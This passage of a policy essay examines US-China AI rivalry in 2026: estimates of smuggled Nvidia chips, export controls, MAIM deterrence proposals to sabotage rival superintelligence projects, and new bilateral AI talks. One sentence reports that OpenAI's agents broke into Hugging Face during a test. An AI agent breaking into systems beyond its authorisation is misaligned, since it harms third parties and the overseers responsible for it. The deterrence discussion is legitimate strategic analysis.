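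For a much larger model, whether a claim is true can depend on which estimate is used. If an official claimed that smuggled chips would let China complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, the claim would be false on Epoch AI's low estimate. It would be true on the median estimate, but only if one developer had half the smuggled chips in one place. But much of the trade seems to go through small dealers. Reporters found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips, and one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time.

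ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 for smuggled chips leaves more than two million. Smuggling therefore probably affects how many experiments Chinese developers can run, and how many customers they can serve, more than whether they can train one particular model.

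The estimates rest on a few cases and some bold assumptions. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in the publicly alleged total. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, but has not said how many it found.

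To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of all smuggling. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thinks the true rate could be between 10% and 80%. New allegations can also quickly change such estimates. Grunewald cites two people who know Alice Huang and say she helped arrange shipments that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. Epoch AI had counted only about 157,000 actual chips in all the cases on its list, although some shipments may be in both counts.

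Chip counts also don't measure how skillfully a company uses its chips. Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning it gets considerably more out of the same amount of computing. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips Moonshot had but didn't know about this improvement would underestimate the company.

Which chips are banned also changes. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a more capable chip than the H100, and the Commerce Department issued a rule for these sales in January. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 have arrived. He estimates that almost half of China's AI computing power comes from chips that are smuggled in or rented abroad (renting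 is usually legal).

He also describes new evidence from Chinese financing documents. According to them, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Because they concern servers in China, they do not confirm what Michael Kratsios wrote about Thailand. Reporters can read them and look for the companies, but the documents do not resolve the other three claims.

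### Sanctions and public pressure

A published claim most often leads to tighter controls. When officials say that chips are getting through, the obvious response is to restrict more products, buyers or countries. But tighter controls can also encourage smuggling. When the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025, it gave buyers a stronger reason to smuggle. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally in the next three months. Supporters of still tighter controls could then cite this smuggling.

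China can respond by restricting exports of rare earth minerals, which American arms and chip manufacturers need, or by relying more on its own suppliers. Asia Times (2026) found that Chinese commentators before the September summit largely agreed that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, though they have an interest in telling Washington that its policy is useless. Still, if China made its own chips, it would have less to lose in a dispute, and the United States would have less influence over it.

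Publication also makes it harder for leaders to do nothing. A president who reads a secret report about DeepSeek can put it aside while he negotiates over tariffs. Once the accusation is public, opponents can ask why he has not acted. The House committees compare Chinese AI with Huawei telecoms equipment and DJI drones, where they say the warning came early and the response "far too late". The comparison is a reasonable criticism of slow governments, but it also makes waiting for better evidence look like negligence.

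### Sabotage and attack

Some strategists expect governments to go much further than sanctions. In early 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, could dominate all the others. In this account, rivals would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, missiles. Each side would know this and hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

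*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states should threaten to stop AI development that crosses certain red lines, mainly an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. It also argues that governments should agree on a ladder of responses, open their data centres to verification and discuss their red lines in advance, so that nobody has to guess what will provoke an attack.

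All of this relies on states being able to tell what their rivals are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that they often could not. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and better use of data, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold also worries that states could see a threat where there is none. If China stockpiled advanced chips to prepare a national cloud service, the United States might conclude that it was racing ahead, which could lead to sabotage and then retaliation.

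Arnold's example follows the same chain of four claims, in which a real stockpile is taken as proof of a hostile project. He adds that fear of missing a breakthrough would make officials less willing to wait for better information, and that each side might strike early because it expected the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, whether or not anybody adopts their plan. They think most forecasts leave months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, enough time to check. They also think a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the exact threshold.

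Poor information would be dangerous even without MAIM, but MAIM makes a false claim more dangerous because it gives governments a recognised reason to attack a laboratory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that this kind of deterrence requires red lines that others can monitor, that governments have communicated clearly and that relate to the activity they want to prevent. Chip counts are fairly easy to monitor but only loosely related to recursion, which is the activity to prevent. Recursion itself is harder to monitor because it takes place in a company's software. None of the published claims about Moonshot or DeepSeek concerns recursion.

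The same paper points out that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to spy on the projects and sabotage them.

Other critics doubt that the threat would work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a country which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that MAIM lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an aggressive rival would at least have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down.

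Two other RAND papers propose ways to make an attack less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace much of the danger to a belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's lead, so that it would not feel forced to prevent one. On their account, a published claim does the most harm when it persuades people that the race is nearly over, which an exaggerated claim could do as well as an accurate one.

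### Three routes to restraint

Intelligence can also show that a rival is less threatening than people think, as Eisenhower's unpublished U-2 photographs did. For AI, much of the reassuring evidence is already public. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. One of its large data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

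Chip smuggling is at least as good evidence of China's weakness as of a threat, though officials almost always present it as evidence of a threat. If about a third of China's AI computing power is smuggled, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, then China depends heavily on American designs and on a supply route that police can disrupt, and so is not about to move far ahead of the United States in computing power.

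Evidence that a rival is weak can support escalation as well as restraint. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Readers may conclude that the United States has time to negotiate, or that it should cut off the memory chips now, while that would hurt most. The same forecast could make officials in Beijing more willing to smuggle chips, or more afraid that Washington wants to shut China out for good.

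A comparison of chips can also give people false reassurance, because a country far behind in computing power can still release a dangerous model. The House committees reject the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in every field that matters for national security, and tests of Zhipu's model support the committees' view on cyberattacks.

Publishing intelligence can also take the place of force. Once officials name a supplier or a method, for example, Nvidia can audit a customer, a bank can refuse a loan, and police in Singapore or Thailand can open an investigation. Israel got Hizballah to move rocket sites in Beirut by disclosing them, without an air strike. For this to work on AI, the claim has to be specific enough for others to act on, as the September advisory partly was and Kratsios's post was not.

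Finally, governments can use disclosed facts as the basis for an agreement. Any limit on training runs would need a common way to measure them, and the calculation above shows how much the result depends on which chips people count and what utilisation they assume. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the 2026 talks to begin with basic terms "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The two sides may find it easier to share facts about accidents than about theft, since discussing an accident need not involve accusing anyone of a crime.

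### The record in 2026

American policy in 2026 moved toward both escalation and restraint, often within the same month. The clearest case of restraint is the treatment of DeepSeek. In 2025 a committee of officials from several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had still not published the listings. It had added no company to the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

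Nothing in that account suggests that officials had come to doubt the evidence against DeepSeek. They put trade first, and the restraint had drawbacks. Some of the unlisted companies had reportedly supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland, and others had allegedly sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. American suppliers are unlikely to recognise such obscure names unless the government publishes them.

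Claims about smuggling multiplied while the government loosened several controls. It allowed H200 sales. As part of a November 2025 trade deal with China, it also suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, as Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* describes. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). If the published claims had been driving policy, the controls should have become tighter.

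The accusations also overlapped with preparations for talks on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* dates the plan for talks to Trump's trip to Beijing in May. Reuters reported on 21 July that officials were preparing the talks, and Kratsios accused Moonshot the next day. On 4 September, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that they would be the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The advisory against the six Chinese companies followed four days later.

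The talks still went ahead, and economic officials met in New York to discuss sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

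The two published texts are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Neither text mentions distillation or smuggled chips.

The two public accusations did not prevent an agreement that both leaders wanted, but it is hard to say what effect they had on it. The White House may have wanted to strengthen its position before negotiating. The timing would fit equally well if the security agencies and the Treasury were doing different jobs without much co-ordination, which may also have been the case.

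The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) cites an American accident as a reason for having the channel. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. If something similar happened to a Chinese system, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from mistaking it for an attack. A telephone line is less useful for settling whether Moonshot copied Claude. Tsinghua CISS also warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue, and complains that China has not published a clear agenda for it.

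Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gave the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a disagreement between the two leaders in its headline. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side has explained how that would work.

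The chip dispute continued regardless. BigGo Finance reported that Washington had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders had left unresolved.

### Where the comparison with Iraq breaks down

So far, escalation over Chinese AI has consisted of accusations, prosecutions, threats of sanctions and some tighter export rules. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's training run or bombed a data centre in response to such a claim. In 2002 the American and British governments wanted public support for a war they were preparing. The White House, by contrast, held back the most obvious penalty when it made its accusations in 2026, and the pressure to do more came largely from Congress and former officials.

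The targets also differ. Iraq was a weak country, already under UN sanctions, and the United States could invade it without fear of nuclear retaliation. China has nuclear weapons and controls minerals that American industry needs. These differences make a deliberate attack on a false pretext much less likely, but far more dangerous if it happened.

There is little doubt that Kimi K3 exists, since anyone can download and test it, whereas searchers never found Iraq's alleged weapons stockpiles. People disagree about how Moonshot made the model, which matters for trade and law but has little bearing on how dangerous it is. If the distillation claim is wrong, a government would be sanctioning a company unfairly, but it could lift the sanctions.

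The comparison with Iraq would be closer if Washington or Beijing adopted a policy of sabotaging rival AI projects. Officials would then be looking for a secret project inside a closed country. Much of their evidence would be purchases of equipment, and they would strongly fear acting too late. They might also have only weeks to decide, whereas the Iraq Survey Group took more than a year to establish that the weapons were not there.
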